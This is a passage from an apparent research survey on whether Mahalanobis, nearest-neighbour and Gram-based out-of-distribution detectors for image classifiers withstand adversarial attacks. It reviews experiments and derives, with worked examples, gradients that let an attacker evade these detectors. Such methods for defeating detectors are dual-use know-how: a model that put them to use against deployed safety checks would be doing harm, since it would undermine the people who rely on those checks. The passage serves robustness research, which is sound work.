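The best evidence for the other two premises comes from Kamoi and Kobayashi's *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020). They asked why the score does so well because they doubted the original explanation, that it mirrors the softmax classifier's confidence. A softmax classifier's features tend to spread outwards from the origin in a different direction for each class, and a single covariance matrix shared by all classes cannot describe that shape.

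They sorted the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix by variance and computed the distance from only some of them. With $y_i$ for the input's deviation along eigenvector $i$, $\lambda_i$ for the variance in that direction and $A$ for the chosen set of directions, the partial distance is

$$\Delta_A^2 = \sum_{i \in A} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

The network was a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and the OOD images showed house numbers. A simple classifier trained on the same sets of directions served as a comparison.

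| Directions used | Classification accuracy (%) | OOD detection, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1 | 93.92 |
| The 9 with the largest variance | 94.1 | 88.09 |
| The other 503 | 20.5 | 94.05 |

The nine largest directions hold about 70% of the variance and everything the simple classifier needs, as expected, since ten class averages differ along at most nine directions. The remaining 503 are nearly useless for classification, but on their own they detect house numbers as well as the full distance does. Euclidean distance, which gives these directions little weight, reached only 89.33%.

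Kamoi and Kobayashi then ignored the classes and measured the distance to the mean of all training features, using one overall covariance. The AUROC was again 93.92%. Ren and colleagues later subtracted this same background distance as uninformative, but the two papers can both be right because they tested different data. House numbers look very different from CIFAR-10 photographs and differ from them even in the low-variance directions. Ren and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and these two datasets are mostly similar in those directions.

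Attacked images behave more like images of house numbers. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that FGSM images vary more than clean ones along the low-variance directions. Li and Li had reported the same for adversarial examples in 2017. Kamoi and Kobayashi also tuned detectors on FGSM images alone and tested them on other attacks. One detector used only the low-variance directions and no class information. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, it reached an AUROC of 99.1% against BIM, an iterative attack much like PGD, and 94.5% against Carlini–Wagner, which uses optimisation to find a small change. The original Mahalanobis detector scored 99.0% and 94.3%.

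Combining scores gave further evidence that outputs and features carry different information. Kamoi and Kobayashi added ODIN, a softmax score with rescaled logits and a pre-processed input, to their class-free distance. This improved detection of OOD images in most cases but made the detector less reliable against adversarial attacks it had not been tuned on, presumably because those attacks manipulate the softmax output directly.

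An attack can leave such traces because the classification loss depends on the features only through the logits, so it does not stop the attack from disturbing the features in other directions. Small disturbances add up across hundreds of directions. Suppose the features are Gaussian and an attack shifts them by one standard deviation in each of the 503 low-variance directions. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a clean image averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. The attack adds 503, which puts the image about 16 standard deviations above the clean average. If the other nine directions share 70% of the variance equally, the squared Euclidean distance rises by less than one standard deviation.

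Squaring also makes small shifts count for little. An attack that shifts the features by only 0.3 standard deviations per direction adds 45 to the squared distance, which is about 1.4 standard deviations of that distance, so many such images would pass. Real features aren't Gaussian, so these numbers are only a guide, but they suggest that the detector should do well against attacks that disturb the features a lot and poorly against those that disturb them a little.

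The experiments on known attacks fit that pattern. Lee and colleagues tested their full detector against four attacks on six combinations of network and dataset, each time tuning it on examples of the attack being tested. DeepFool, which stops as soon as the label flips, was the hardest to detect in five of the six. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the AUROC was 99.57% for BIM and 91.57% for DeepFool. When they tuned the detector on FGSM images only, it still reached 98.91% against BIM but fell to 78.06% against DeepFool. The difference seems likely to come from how far each attack pushes the features past the class boundary. The largest change to any pixel value doesn't explain it, since that change was bigger on average for DeepFool (0.36) than for BIM (0.26).

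The low-variance directions don't fully explain how well DeepFool is detected, either. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's test with a CIFAR-100 ResNet, discarding the class information lowered the AUROC against DeepFool from 85.3% to 73.5%.

### Garbage images aimed at the detector

In all these tests the attacker ignored the detector. Lee and colleagues also tried an attack on the Mahalanobis distance itself, in an appendix to their 2018 paper. They chose a target class and searched for an image that minimises the distance to that class's mean.

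They ran the search on a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, once using only the penultimate layer and once using the end of every residual block. The resulting images looked like random noise, but the classifier assigned them to the target class.

They then measured how well four detectors could tell these garbage images from CIFAR-10 test photographs: softmax, ODIN, their own Mahalanobis detector, and LID, which uses distances to nearest neighbours to estimate how many dimensions the features fill locally. The Mahalanobis detector did best in both versions of the test, but the paper presents the results as bar charts without exact figures, so its lead is hard to measure. Lee and colleagues concluded that their method is robust to such attacks. They added that an attacker would need the class means and the covariance, which can't be computed without information about the training data,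 and that assuming an attacker has this information is not a mild assumption.

A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance can catch even images made to minimise that distance, partly because the attack and the detector used different functions. The full detector pre-processes each image and then adds up the layers' scores with learned weights, and the attack's objective includes neither step. When the attack used only the penultimate layer, the detector could still catch the image using earlier layers.

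The pre-processing may have mattered most, since Lee and colleagues describe it as very useful against garbage images. It shifts every image in the direction that shortens its distance. An ordinary photograph's distance can still shrink, but a garbage image's distance is already near a minimum, so a step of fixed size reduces it little or even overshoots. This separates the two groups. An attacker who knew about the pre-processing could include it in the objective, but the appendix doesn't test this.

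The attack's freedom to change the image without limit also weakens the conclusion. The search could in principle end at an ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph, which the detector would accept, so images that pass certainly exist. When an unlimited attack fails to find one, the most likely explanation is a weak search, and Athalye and colleagues list this kind of failure as a warning sign. The appendix reports no distances reached and no restarts that would rule out a weak search.

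The test also omits the attacks that matter most in practice, which alter a photograph within a perturbation budget, either to make an OOD image pass as ID or to give an ID image a wrong label without the detector flagging it. The experiment does show that images optimised for one layer's distance do not necessarily fool the complete 2018 detector, but that falls well short of showing robustness to a white-box attacker.

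### Sixteen detectors under four attacks

The largest set of results in favour of the Mahalanobis distance comes from Lorenz and colleagues, who added attacks to the OpenOOD benchmark and ran sixteen post-hoc detectors on the attacked images. They used FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and masked PGD, which changes only one patch of the image.

Lorenz and colleagues argue that an OOD detector should flag an attacked photograph of a cat, even though it still shows a cat, because the attack changes which parts of the image the network relies on. They measured this change with Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions behind a prediction, and added the shift in these maps to their definition of an adversarial OOD input. The shift is another trace of the attack, although the detectors in the benchmark don't use heat maps.

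The table gives results for PGD attacks on a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. Two of the detectors in it help show where the advantage comes from. KL matching compares all the class probabilities with a typical set for each class. ViM measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of variation and weighs that against the energy.

| Detector | What it reads | AUROC under PGD (%) |
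|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Features | 99.95 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Features | 95.23 |
| Nearest neighbours | Features | 55.74 |
| KL matching | Class probabilities | 40.77 |
| ViM | Features and logits | 5.16 |
| Softmax | Logits | 4.08 |
| Energy | Logits | 0.12 |
| Gram (as labelled in the benchmark) | Channel correlations | 0.07 |

The 99.95% score is surprising because Zhang and colleagues found the same detector close to chance on near-OOD images for the same dataset. Plain Mahalanobis distance seems to be much better at detecting PGD's changes to a photograph than at detecting an unfamiliar object.

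The advantage belongs to the two Mahalanobis scores, not to feature-space detectors in general. The nearest-neighbour score uses the same penultimate features but did little better than chance. On ImageNet it stayed below 70% under all four attacks, with 68.43% for FGSM, 58.09% for DeepFool and 48.40% for masked PGD. The obvious difference is the covariance, which Lorenz and colleagues also point to. The nearest-neighbour score treats all directions alike, so it is less sensitive to small disturbances in the low-variance ones. An attack that pushes an image far into the wrong class may also bring its features close to those of many training images in that class.

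ViM uses the directions that Kamoi and Kobayashi found informative, but it doesn't rescale them by their variance, and it combines them with the logits. Under PGD, the inflated logits probably outweigh any signal from those directions.

The result for relative Mahalanobis is harder to reconcile with this argument. Subtracting the background distance should cancel most of the contribution from low-variance directions. If the robustness came only from those directions, the relative score should have lost nearly all of it, but its AUROC fell by less than five points. Either the cancellation is far from complete on attacked images, or PGD also leaves the features in an unusual place along the directions that separate the classes. I suspect both, but neither explanation has been tested directly. The relative score is also less safe than its AUROC suggests, because it accepted 37.47% of attacked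 photographs at the threshold that accepts 95% of clean ones.

On CIFAR-10 the differences under PGD were smaller. Relative Mahalanobis scored 82.70%, nearest neighbours 69.18%, KL matching 60.91%, ViM 56.83% and softmax 43.62%. Here nearest neighbours did lead softmax, by about 26 points, but not against DeepFool, where nearest neighbours scored 85.84% and softmax 86.85%.

DeepFool also lowered the Mahalanobis result the most. On the ImageNet network, the plain distance scored 99.95% under PGD but 49.18% under DeepFool, which is no better than guessing and worse than nearest neighbours under the same attack. An attacker can get this result without knowing that a detector exists, by stopping the attack once the label has changed.

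### Doubts about the Gram result

The Gram detector has the lowest score in the table, 0.07%, below even the energy score. There are reasons not to conclude from this that the correlations between channels are worse than useless under attack.

An AUROC so close to zero means that in almost every pair of attacked and clean photographs, the attacked one deviated less from the recorded ranges. In Sastry and Oore's published method, clean photographs already deviate only slightly. PGD on the classification loss does not optimise for bringing thousands of correlations back into range, and it tends to push activations to extremes, so it would be surprising if it almost always made photographs deviate less than clean ones.

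The benchmark's implementation may be responsible. If OpenOOD sums the channels before checking the range, as the pytorch-ood code does, Lorenz and colleagues tested a different score from the published one. That would explain poor detection, but it doesn't obviously explain a result near zero, because the summed version should also flag inputs whose activations grow.

A simpler mix-up is also possible, because Lorenz and colleagues' overview of the detectors credits "GRAM" to a 2021 paper by Huang, Geng and Li, which is about gradients, not Gram matrices. The detector in that paper treats an image as familiar when the network's output is far from uniform across the classes, so PGD should drive its AUROC towards zero, as it does with energy. The mistake could easily be just a slip in the reference list. Until someone repeats the test with the original formulas, though, the 0.07% is weak evidence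 about Gram matrices, and so is the same detector's score of about 23% under PGD on CIFAR-10.

### An unequal test

A larger reservation about the whole benchmark is that all four attacks target the classifier, which affects the detectors very unequally. Attacking the classifier is nearly the same as attacking the softmax and energy scores, because both rise with the logit that PGD inflates. This is not true of the Mahalanobis distance, because the attack's loss has no term that rewards staying close to the training features. The gap between 99.95% and 0.12% is therefore between a detector that PGD did not target and one that it targeted almost directly.

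Lorenz and colleagues don't regard defence against adaptive attacks as the ultimate goal for OOD detectors. That is reasonable if the concern is an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. The evidence that the Mahalanobis distance works against such an attacker is strong, provided the attack overshoots the class boundary, as PGD does.

The third premise supports the case much less once the attacker adds the Mahalanobis distance to the loss. The gradient of the squared distance with respect to the features is $2\hat\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\hat\mu_c)$, which is steepest in the low-variance directions, so a direct attack would start by removing the disturbances the detector relies on.

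## The case that a direct attack defeats them

The attacker controls the image from which the backbone computes its features. If small changes to the pixels can move the features a long way, they can also move any score computed from those features. On this view, a detector cannot be much more robust than its backbone.

### The gradient of the Mahalanobis score

To attack the score, an attacker needs its gradient with respect to the pixels. Write $J(x)$ for the Jacobian of the backbone, a table with one row per feature and one column per pixel value that records how much each feature changes when a pixel value changes slightly. By the chain rule,

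$$\nabla_x M(x) = -2\, J(x)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big),$$

where $c$ is the class with the nearest mean. The attacker computes this from right to left:

1. Subtract the nearest class mean from the features.
2. Multiply by the inverse covariance, which enlarges the offset in directions where the training features barely vary.
3. Carry the result back through the network to the pixels.

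The last step is ordinary backpropagation, which also gives the gradient of the classification loss, so attacking the detector takes about as much computation as attacking the classifier.

The earlier example had two features with variances 4 and 0.01, and an input that lay (2, 0.3) away from the nearest mean. Its squared distance was 1 + 9 = 10. The gradient of the squared distance with respect to the two offsets is

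$$\left(\frac{2 \cdot 2}{4},\; \frac{2 \cdot 0.3}{0.01}\right) = (1,\; 60).$$

Moving the second offset from 0.3 to 0.1 cuts the squared distance from 10 to 2. Moving the first offset by the same amount, from 2 to 1.8, cuts it only from 10 to 9.81. The direction that caused the detector to flag the input is therefore also the one where a small change reduces the distance most.

That is true only if the attacker can move the second feature by changing the pixels. A feature that barely varies across the training images might also barely respond to any change in the pixels, and then the small entries in $J(x)$ would cancel the large ones in $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$. This is unlikely, because ordinary attacks leave traces in the low-variance directions, which shows that small pixel changes do move the features there.

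The dependence on the backbone can also be written as a bound. Suppose that changing the image by a vector $\delta$ moves the features by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. If $d(x)$ is the Mahalanobis distance before squaring and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest variance along any eigenvector, then

$$|d(x+\delta) - d(x)| \le \frac{L\,\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}.$$

In the example, dividing by $\sqrt{0.01}$ multiplies the possible movement by ten. The nearest-neighbour distance has no such multiplier, since it changes by at most as much as the normalised features move, but it also depends on how far an attack can move those features through the backbone. The bound gives only the maximum possible damage, and an attack may do much less.

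An attacker who also wants a wrong label has to fool both the classifier and the detector, but for the Mahalanobis score these goals needn't conflict much. The classifier hardly uses the low-variance directions, so bringing the features back to typical values along them should leave the wrong label in place. The attacker can also move the features towards the mean of the wrong class, where the classifier would give the wrong label and the detector would accept the image as in-distribution.

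### An early attack on density in feature space

This kind of attack is older than the Mahalanobis detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. One of them, by Feinman and colleagues, estimates how densely the training features surround an input in the last hidden layer:

$$\text{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|f(x)-f(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

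Here $X_t$ contains the training images of the predicted class $t$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. The detector flags an input if its density is low. Carlini and Wagner describe the detector as effectively a nearest-neighbour classifier on network features, so it is a useful precedent for the detectors in this report.

On CIFAR-10 it failed without any adaptation. In 80% of cases the adversarial image had a higher density than the photograph it came from. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it did catch ordinary attacks, so Carlini and Wagner added a penalty to their loss:

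$$\max\big(-\log \text{KDE}(x') - m,\; 0\big)$$

They set $m$ to the median of $-\log \text{KDE}$ on the training images, so the penalty is zero once the attacked image looks more typical than half of them. They first made an ordinary adversarial image, then altered it further to lower the penalty. The resulting digits evaded the detector, but the average change, in Euclidean length (the L2 norm), rose from 2.05 on an undefended network to 3.81, which is large enough for people to start noticing.

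The penalty uses the logarithm of the density, and whether an attack works can depend on the form of the loss. Another of the ten detectors measures how much a network's predictions vary when parts of it are randomly switched off. It still detected 60% of the images in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt, but with a better loss they fooled it 98% of the time.

### Matching the features of a familiar image

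An attacker doesn't even need the detector's formula. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithm for Out-Of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder*, start from an OOD image and change it until its features match those of a chosen ID image, by minimising

$$\|f(x') - f(x_{\text{in}})\|_2^2.$$

If the two images' features match exactly, every score computed from those features is the same for both, including the Mahalanobis distance, the nearest-neighbour distance and the softmax score.

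They argue that such matches must exist because the network compresses its input. An 18-layer ResNet for ImageNet turns 150,528 pixel values into 512 features, so huge numbers of images must share the same features. This argument is sound, but it doesn't establish whether a match lies close to a particular OOD image, or whether gradient descent can find it.

The experiments are more convincing. Liang and colleagues took a chest X-ray, a lung scan and an image of random noise, and altered each one to match the features of 1,000 ImageNet photographs in turn. For most pairs, the average error in the features was below 0.1% of the largest feature value. The X-ray and the scan needed only small changes, with an L2 limit of 5, or about three brightness steps per pixel value. The softmax score had an AUROC of 50% on the noise images and about 64% on the X-rays and scans. Since the attack is meant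 to match the ID image, not to score higher than it, 50% is complete success. The small remaining errors probably explain the 64%.

Liang and colleagues also attacked two of the detectors directly, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector, which they simplified by weighting all layers equally, the AUROC was 50.0% with and without input pre-processing. Lee and colleagues had found pre-processing very useful for catching garbage images, but it made detection worse when the attack only matched the features and did not account for pre-processing. In that case, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 46.7% without pre-processing to 17.9% with it, so the detector usually rated the altered noise as more familiar than real photographs.

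The Gram detector also fell to 50.0% in a test on 500 images from each dataset. Liang and colleagues used the detector's original code but stopped at the fifth power because higher powers produced unusable gradients. This test is better evidence about the published method than the doubtful 0.07% from Lorenz and colleagues' benchmark, because it attacks the intended score and its result has an obvious explanation.

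All these CIFAR attacks started from random noise and had an L2 limit of 10, almost six times the largest L2 change that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows on images of this size. They show that unrecognisable images can pass both detectors, but not that an attacker can make a particular photograph pass with changes nobody would notice.

Some OOD images share their features with ID images before anyone attacks them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so it hadn't learned features that separate them. In a second test, they trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD features from ImageNet networks, information no real detector has, and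 it still couldn't fully separate the harder datasets. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a more flexible classifier might do better on the same features. Still, an attacker who can choose the OOD image can start with one that is already close to passing as ID.

### Small perturbations against vision transformers

In June 2021, the strongest results for telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 came from large vision transformers combined with the Mahalanobis distance. Because these networks were larger and had better features, one could hope they would be harder to attack. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, attacked one of these detectors. Its AUROC on clean images was 97.98%, above the roughly 96% he gives for people.

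Fort altered images using the sign of the score's gradient. This raised the distance for a CIFAR-100 photograph of a crab from about 1,000, typical of ID images, to about 2,800, typical of OOD ones. It lowered the distance for a CIFAR-10 airplane from about 2,800 to about 600. He reports $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, about a fortieth of one brightness level. In his formulas this is the size of each step in an iterative attack, so the total change may have been larger, though the pictures look the same.

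For a fairer comparison, he altered 128 OOD images in 30 steps, with a maximum change of 1/255 (one brightness level), and measured the AUROC. All figures are in percent.

| Score | OOD images | Clean AUROC | Attacked at 384×384 pixels | Attacked at 32×32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | CIFAR-10 | 94.28 | 27.48 | – |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 97.98 | 41.33 | 93.11 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 97.11 | 71.84 | 90.13 |
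| Mahalanobis | House numbers | 99.40 | 34.47 | – |
| Relative Mahalanobis | House numbers | 97.19 | 43.22 | – |

The last column shows a much smaller drop. CIFAR images measure 32×32 pixels, and the transformer needs them enlarged to 384×384. In the main test, Fort altered the enlarged image, which has 144 times as many pixel values. When he altered the original image before enlargement, the same budget lowered the Mahalanobis detector's score by only 4.87 points. Which figure matters depends on whether an attacker can alter the image before or after it is enlarged. Someone who supplies the file will usually alter it before, although a file can also arrive at full resolution.

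Relative Mahalanobis held up best against attacked CIFAR-10 images at the higher resolution. The gradient offers a plausible reason, because the relative score subtracts the distance to a background Gaussian and the gradient subtracts too:

$$\nabla_x \text{RMD}_c = 2J(x)^\top\left[\hat\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big) - \Sigma_0^{-1}\big(f(x)-\mu_0\big)\right]$$

In the example, the second feature had the same mean and variance in every class, so its two gradient contributions of 60 cancel. For the first feature, with a background variance of 16, the gradient is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The gradient with respect to the features shrinks from (1, 60) to (0.75, 0), so the attacker can no longer change the score through the second feature, which previously had the larger effect.

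A smaller gradient doesn't help if the gap between ID and OOD scores shrinks too. The airplane's relative score only had to fall from about 300 to about −50 for the image to pass as ID. With house numbers as the OOD images, the relative score did only about nine points better under attack, and both scores were below chance.

Fort also averaged the scores of two networks and attacked the average. At a resolution of 224×224, averaging raised the attacked AUROC of the Mahalanobis score to 68.67%, compared with 56.14% and 54.94% for the individual networks. The AUROC of the relative Mahalanobis score rose from about 69% to 78.64%. Fooling two networks with one perturbation is harder, but a budget of one brightness step still greatly reduced the AUROC of both averaged scores.

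*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) used the more usual budget of 8/255 and ran ten steps of PGD on the detector's own score. It attacked the ID images, the OOD images, or both, and averaged the results over eight OOD datasets. The table gives AUROCs in percent for CIFAR-10. The backbone in the second group of rows was trained on attacked images, using helper-based adversarial training (HAT).

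| Backbone and score | Clean | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, softmax | 97.5 | 44.8 | 17.2 | 0.2 |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| Vision transformer, relative Mahalanobis | 95.1 | 42.7 | 44.6 | 2.5 |
| HAT, softmax | 77.0 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 32.5 |
| HAT, Mahalanobis | 78.9 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 36.9 |
| HAT, relative Mahalanobis | 87.8 | 60.2 | 60.6 | 25.8 |

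On the vision transformer, every attacked score is below chance. Compared with softmax, Mahalanobis makes it much harder for an attacker to pass an OOD image off as ID (49.5% against 17.2%), but much easier to cause a false alarm (13.6% against 44.8%). CIFAR-100 gave the same pattern. This asymmetry makes sense because the Mahalanobis distance is a sum over hundreds of directions. An attacker can raise it without limit by pushing the features out along any sensitive direction, but to lower it must reduce all the large offsets together.

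The HAT rows fit the claim that the detectors' weakness comes from the backbone. With both sides attacked, the same Mahalanobis formula has an AUROC of 36.9% on the HAT backbone and 0.0% on the other. Its clean AUROC is lower on the HAT backbone, at 78.9% compared with 99.5%. The two backbones probably differ in more than their training method, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The attack is also fairly short, at ten steps, and a longer one could lower any of these numbers.

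The same paper measured how much the choice of target matters by testing OSAD, a defence whose designers had evaluated it by attacking only the classifier. Under that attack, OSAD's detection AUROC was 81.3%, close to its clean value of 82.7%. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the detection score, the AUROC fell to 54.4%. The benchmark of Lorenz and colleagues also evaluates detectors using attacks on the classifier, not on the detection score.

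### Large perturbations that keep the label

The most detailed test of an adaptive attack on the Mahalanobis score comes from Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, published in July 2026. His setting inverts the usual one. The attacker has to change the image by at least a minimum amount, and the classifier has to keep the correct label:

$$\|x' - x\|_2 \ge \epsilon_l \quad \text{and the prediction for } x' \text{ is still } y$$

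The attack lowers the classification loss for the true label $y$. Whenever a step leaves the image too close to the original, the attack pushes it back out to the minimum distance. The resulting image looks like coloured noise, but the classifier labels it correctly with almost total confidence. In a pilot with five people, recognition fell from 85% on clean CIFAR-10 images to 8% at the largest perturbations.

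Borji set each detector's threshold to give 5% false alarms on held-out clean images. On an 18-layer ResNet, the softmax and energy detectors flagged 0% of the altered images. The Mahalanobis detector flagged 100%, even at a minimum change of 1, where people still recognised 88% of them. It flagged only 70% of ordinary house-number images, so it was more sensitive to these perturbations than to a real change of dataset. A larger ResNet gave nearly the same split between the detectors on ten ImageNet classes.

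He then added the distance to the attacker's loss,

$$\text{CE}(f(x'), y) + \lambda\, d_{\text{Maha}}(x'),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and $f(x')$ here stands for the network's output. The change had an L2 length of about 12 throughout, roughly seven times what 8/255 allows.

| Weight $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
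| Label kept (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 77 | 11 |
| Flagged by the attacked detector (%) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flagged by a detector fitted on other data (%) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flagged by softmax (%) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 34 | 1 |

A weight of 0.001 on the distance term cut detection from 100% to 0% without lowering the attack's success rate or shrinking the perturbation. The attack kept working up to a weight of 0.02. Above that, the distance term began to dominate, and the attack often failed to produce the label the attacker wanted. The attacker had to choose the weight with some care, but the working range spanned a factor of twenty.

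Borji repeated the attack on an adversarially trained ResNet and again took detection from 100% to 0%. This is consistent with the better results on HAT backbones, because adversarial training protects against small changes and Borji's were large.

He also tried variations on the detector, and the failures had different causes:

- On a small vision transformer, the Mahalanobis detector was already weak before anyone attacked it. It flagged 43% of the images at an L2 length of about 12 and 50% at the largest size he tried, but only 1% at the smallest. Adding the distance with a weight of 0.001 brought the 43% down to 0%.
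- A nearest-neighbour detector based on cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of feature vectors, flagged 0% even when the attacker ignored it. The altered images still pointed the same way as the training features, presumably because the attack strengthens the evidence for the correct class. There was nothing left for an adaptive attack to defeat.
- A Mahalanobis detector on an earlier layer still flagged 22% of the images when the attack targeted only the penultimate layer. With both layers in the loss, detection fell to 0% at each.
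- A detector with a separate covariance matrix for each class seemed to resist completely, flagging every adapted image at every weight. Its threshold came from the same images Borji had used to fit it, and on fresh clean images it raised a false alarm 77% of the time. With a properly set threshold, it flagged none of the adapted images.

The last case is an easy mistake to make because a covariance matrix for 512 features has 131,328 distinct entries, and CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class to estimate them from. The matrix fits those images so closely that their distances are too short, and a threshold based on them rejects most new images. A detector that rejects nearly everything also rejects nearly every attack, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate on new images.

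Borji's attacker has two advantages over the usual one, who wants a wrong label within 8/255. The perturbation has no upper limit, and the attacker wants the correct label, so both terms of the loss draw the features towards the same class. Fort, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues, kept to small budgets, but they attacked the score without targeting a particular label. None of the three studies tested whether a Mahalanobis detector misses an attack that produces a wrong label within a small budget. The geometry suggests that it would, because the features need correcting in directions the classifier hardly uses.

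### How much the attacker has to know

The defenders' reply, which Lee and colleagues made about the class means and the covariance, is that these attackers know too much.

Borji fitted a second detector on data that the attacked detector had not used, and the same images evaded it just as completely. The means and covariance are averages over many images, so a different sample from the same source gives nearly the same values. If a class has 5,000 images, the sampling error in its mean is only about 1.4% of a feature's standard deviation. An attacker who knows the type of detector and has similar data can therefore estimate its means and covariance.

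Carlini and Wagner had found the same for kernel density on MNIST. They gave the defender the first 95% of the training data and the attacker the last 5%. The attacker built a separate density estimate from that 5%, and the attack succeeded with no increase in distortion. The feature-matching attack of Liang and colleagues needs even less, because it takes its target from a single ID image and its loss doesn't use the detector's means or covariance.

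So keeping the detector's parameters secret offers little protection, but in all of these tests the attacker still had access to the backbone. Even against the detector fitted on other data, Borji's attacker used the classifier's own gradients. His transfer results suggest that a private backbone would hinder this attack much more than private means and covariances would. At a minimum change of 12, only 50% of the images made on the ResNet kept their label on a second network, and only 23% did in the other direction. Between two ImageNet networks the share was 10%, and it fell to zero for larger changes. This evidence is indirect, because the figures measure whether the label survives on the second network, not whether the image evades a detector there. An operator who adds a post-hoc detector to a publicly available network doesn't have the protection of a private backbone.

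## Whether non-differentiable steps protect a detector

The attacks on the Mahalanobis score used the ordinary gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. A nearest-neighbour detector searches and sorts stored features, and the Gram detector compares thousands of values with recorded ranges. Neither operation looks differentiable. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *AdvKnn*, count nearest-neighbour methods among the toughest defences partly because they hinder the gradients that guide an attack. How much protection this gives depends on which of four meanings of "non-differentiable" applies.

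### Four kinds of non-differentiability

- Kinks. The function bends sharply at some points but has a useful gradient everywhere else. The absolute value $|x|$ has no slope at 0, but an attack almost never lands exactly there. Most image classifiers contain thousands of kinks already, because they replace negative activations with zero (a function called ReLU), and PGD works on them.
- Flat steps. The output jumps between constant values, as in rounding, counting votes, ranking or predicting a label. The gradient exists almost everywhere, but it is zero, so it gives the attacker no direction.
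- Software limits. The function has a gradient, but the program doesn't supply it. A search library, for example, typically returns neighbours and distances as plain numbers, with no record of how they depend on the image.
- Randomness. The output varies from run to run, so the gradient from a single run can point the wrong way.

Sorting the parts of the three detectors this way gives mostly kinks and software limits.

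| Part of the detector | Kind | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis: choice of the nearest class | Kink | Use the gradient for the class that is nearest now |
| Mahalanobis: the sign in the input pre-processing | Flat step | Take the gradient at the altered image |
| Nearest neighbours: choice of the $k$-th neighbour | Kink | Hold the neighbour fixed for one step, then search again |
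| Nearest neighbours: search index | Software limit | Look up the stored vector and recompute the distance |
| Gram: edges of the ranges | Kink | Use the gradient on the side where the value lies |
| Gram: predicted class, which selects the ranges | Flat step | Choose one class and use its ranges throughout |
| Gram: high powers and roots | Software limit | Rescale the numbers or use higher precision |

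None of the three detectors uses random numbers when scoring an image. Sun and colleagues sample 1% of the training features at random, but the operator can draw that sample once and reuse it.

An attacker can compute a useful gradient through the Mahalanobis pre-processing even though the sign function it uses has zero slope. The detector adds the signs to the image, $\hat{x} = x + \varepsilon s$, and a small change to $x$ usually leaves the signs $s$ unchanged. $\hat{x}$ then changes by the same amount as $x$, so the gradient of $M(\hat{x})$ with respect to $x$ is $\nabla M$ evaluated at $\hat{x}$. To obtain it, the attacker computes $\varepsilon s$, treats it as a constant and backpropagates. This gradient is exact except where a sign flips.

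### The gradient of a neighbour distance

Write $z$ for the test image's feature vector, scaled to length one, and $z_{(k)}$ for its current $k$-th neighbour. While that neighbour stays the same, the distance has an ordinary gradient:

$$r_k(z) = \|z - z_{(k)}\|_2, \qquad \nabla_z r_k = \frac{z - z_{(k)}}{r_k}$$

The gradient with respect to the pixels also has to pass through the scaling and the backbone:

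$$\nabla_x r_k = J(x)^\top \, \frac{I - zz^\top}{\|f(x)\|_2} \, \frac{z - z_{(k)}}{r_k}$$

The matrix $I - zz^\top$ removes the component of the gradient that would only change the feature vector's length. Dividing by $\|f(x)\|_2$ shrinks the gradient when the feature vector is long, but PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so this doesn't slow it down. Once the search index has identified the neighbour, computing the gradient takes only subtraction and backpropagation.

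In the earlier example, the three stored features, once scaled, lie at angles of 0°, 36.9° and 90°, and the test feature lies at 53.1°. With $k = 2$, the detector uses the distance to the second-nearest neighbour, the one at 90°. This distance is 0.63, above the limit of 0.5. Its gradient is (0.6, −0.2)/0.63 = (0.95, −0.32), so moving the test feature against the gradient, towards 90°, reduces the distance. The distance reaches 0.5 at 61.0°, and moving the feature slightly past that angle gets the image accepted.

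| Angle of the test feature | 18.4° | 45° | 53.1° | 61.0° | 63.4° | 70° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the second neighbour | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

At 63.4° the features at 36.9° and 90° are equally far away, and beyond this point the one at 36.9° becomes the second nearest. The distance doesn't jump, but its gradient reverses, so the attack can get no lower than 0.46. If the limit were 0.4, the attack would get stuck and the detector would look robust, even though it would accept a position at 18.4°. The attack can't reach that position from 53.1° without first increasing the distance.

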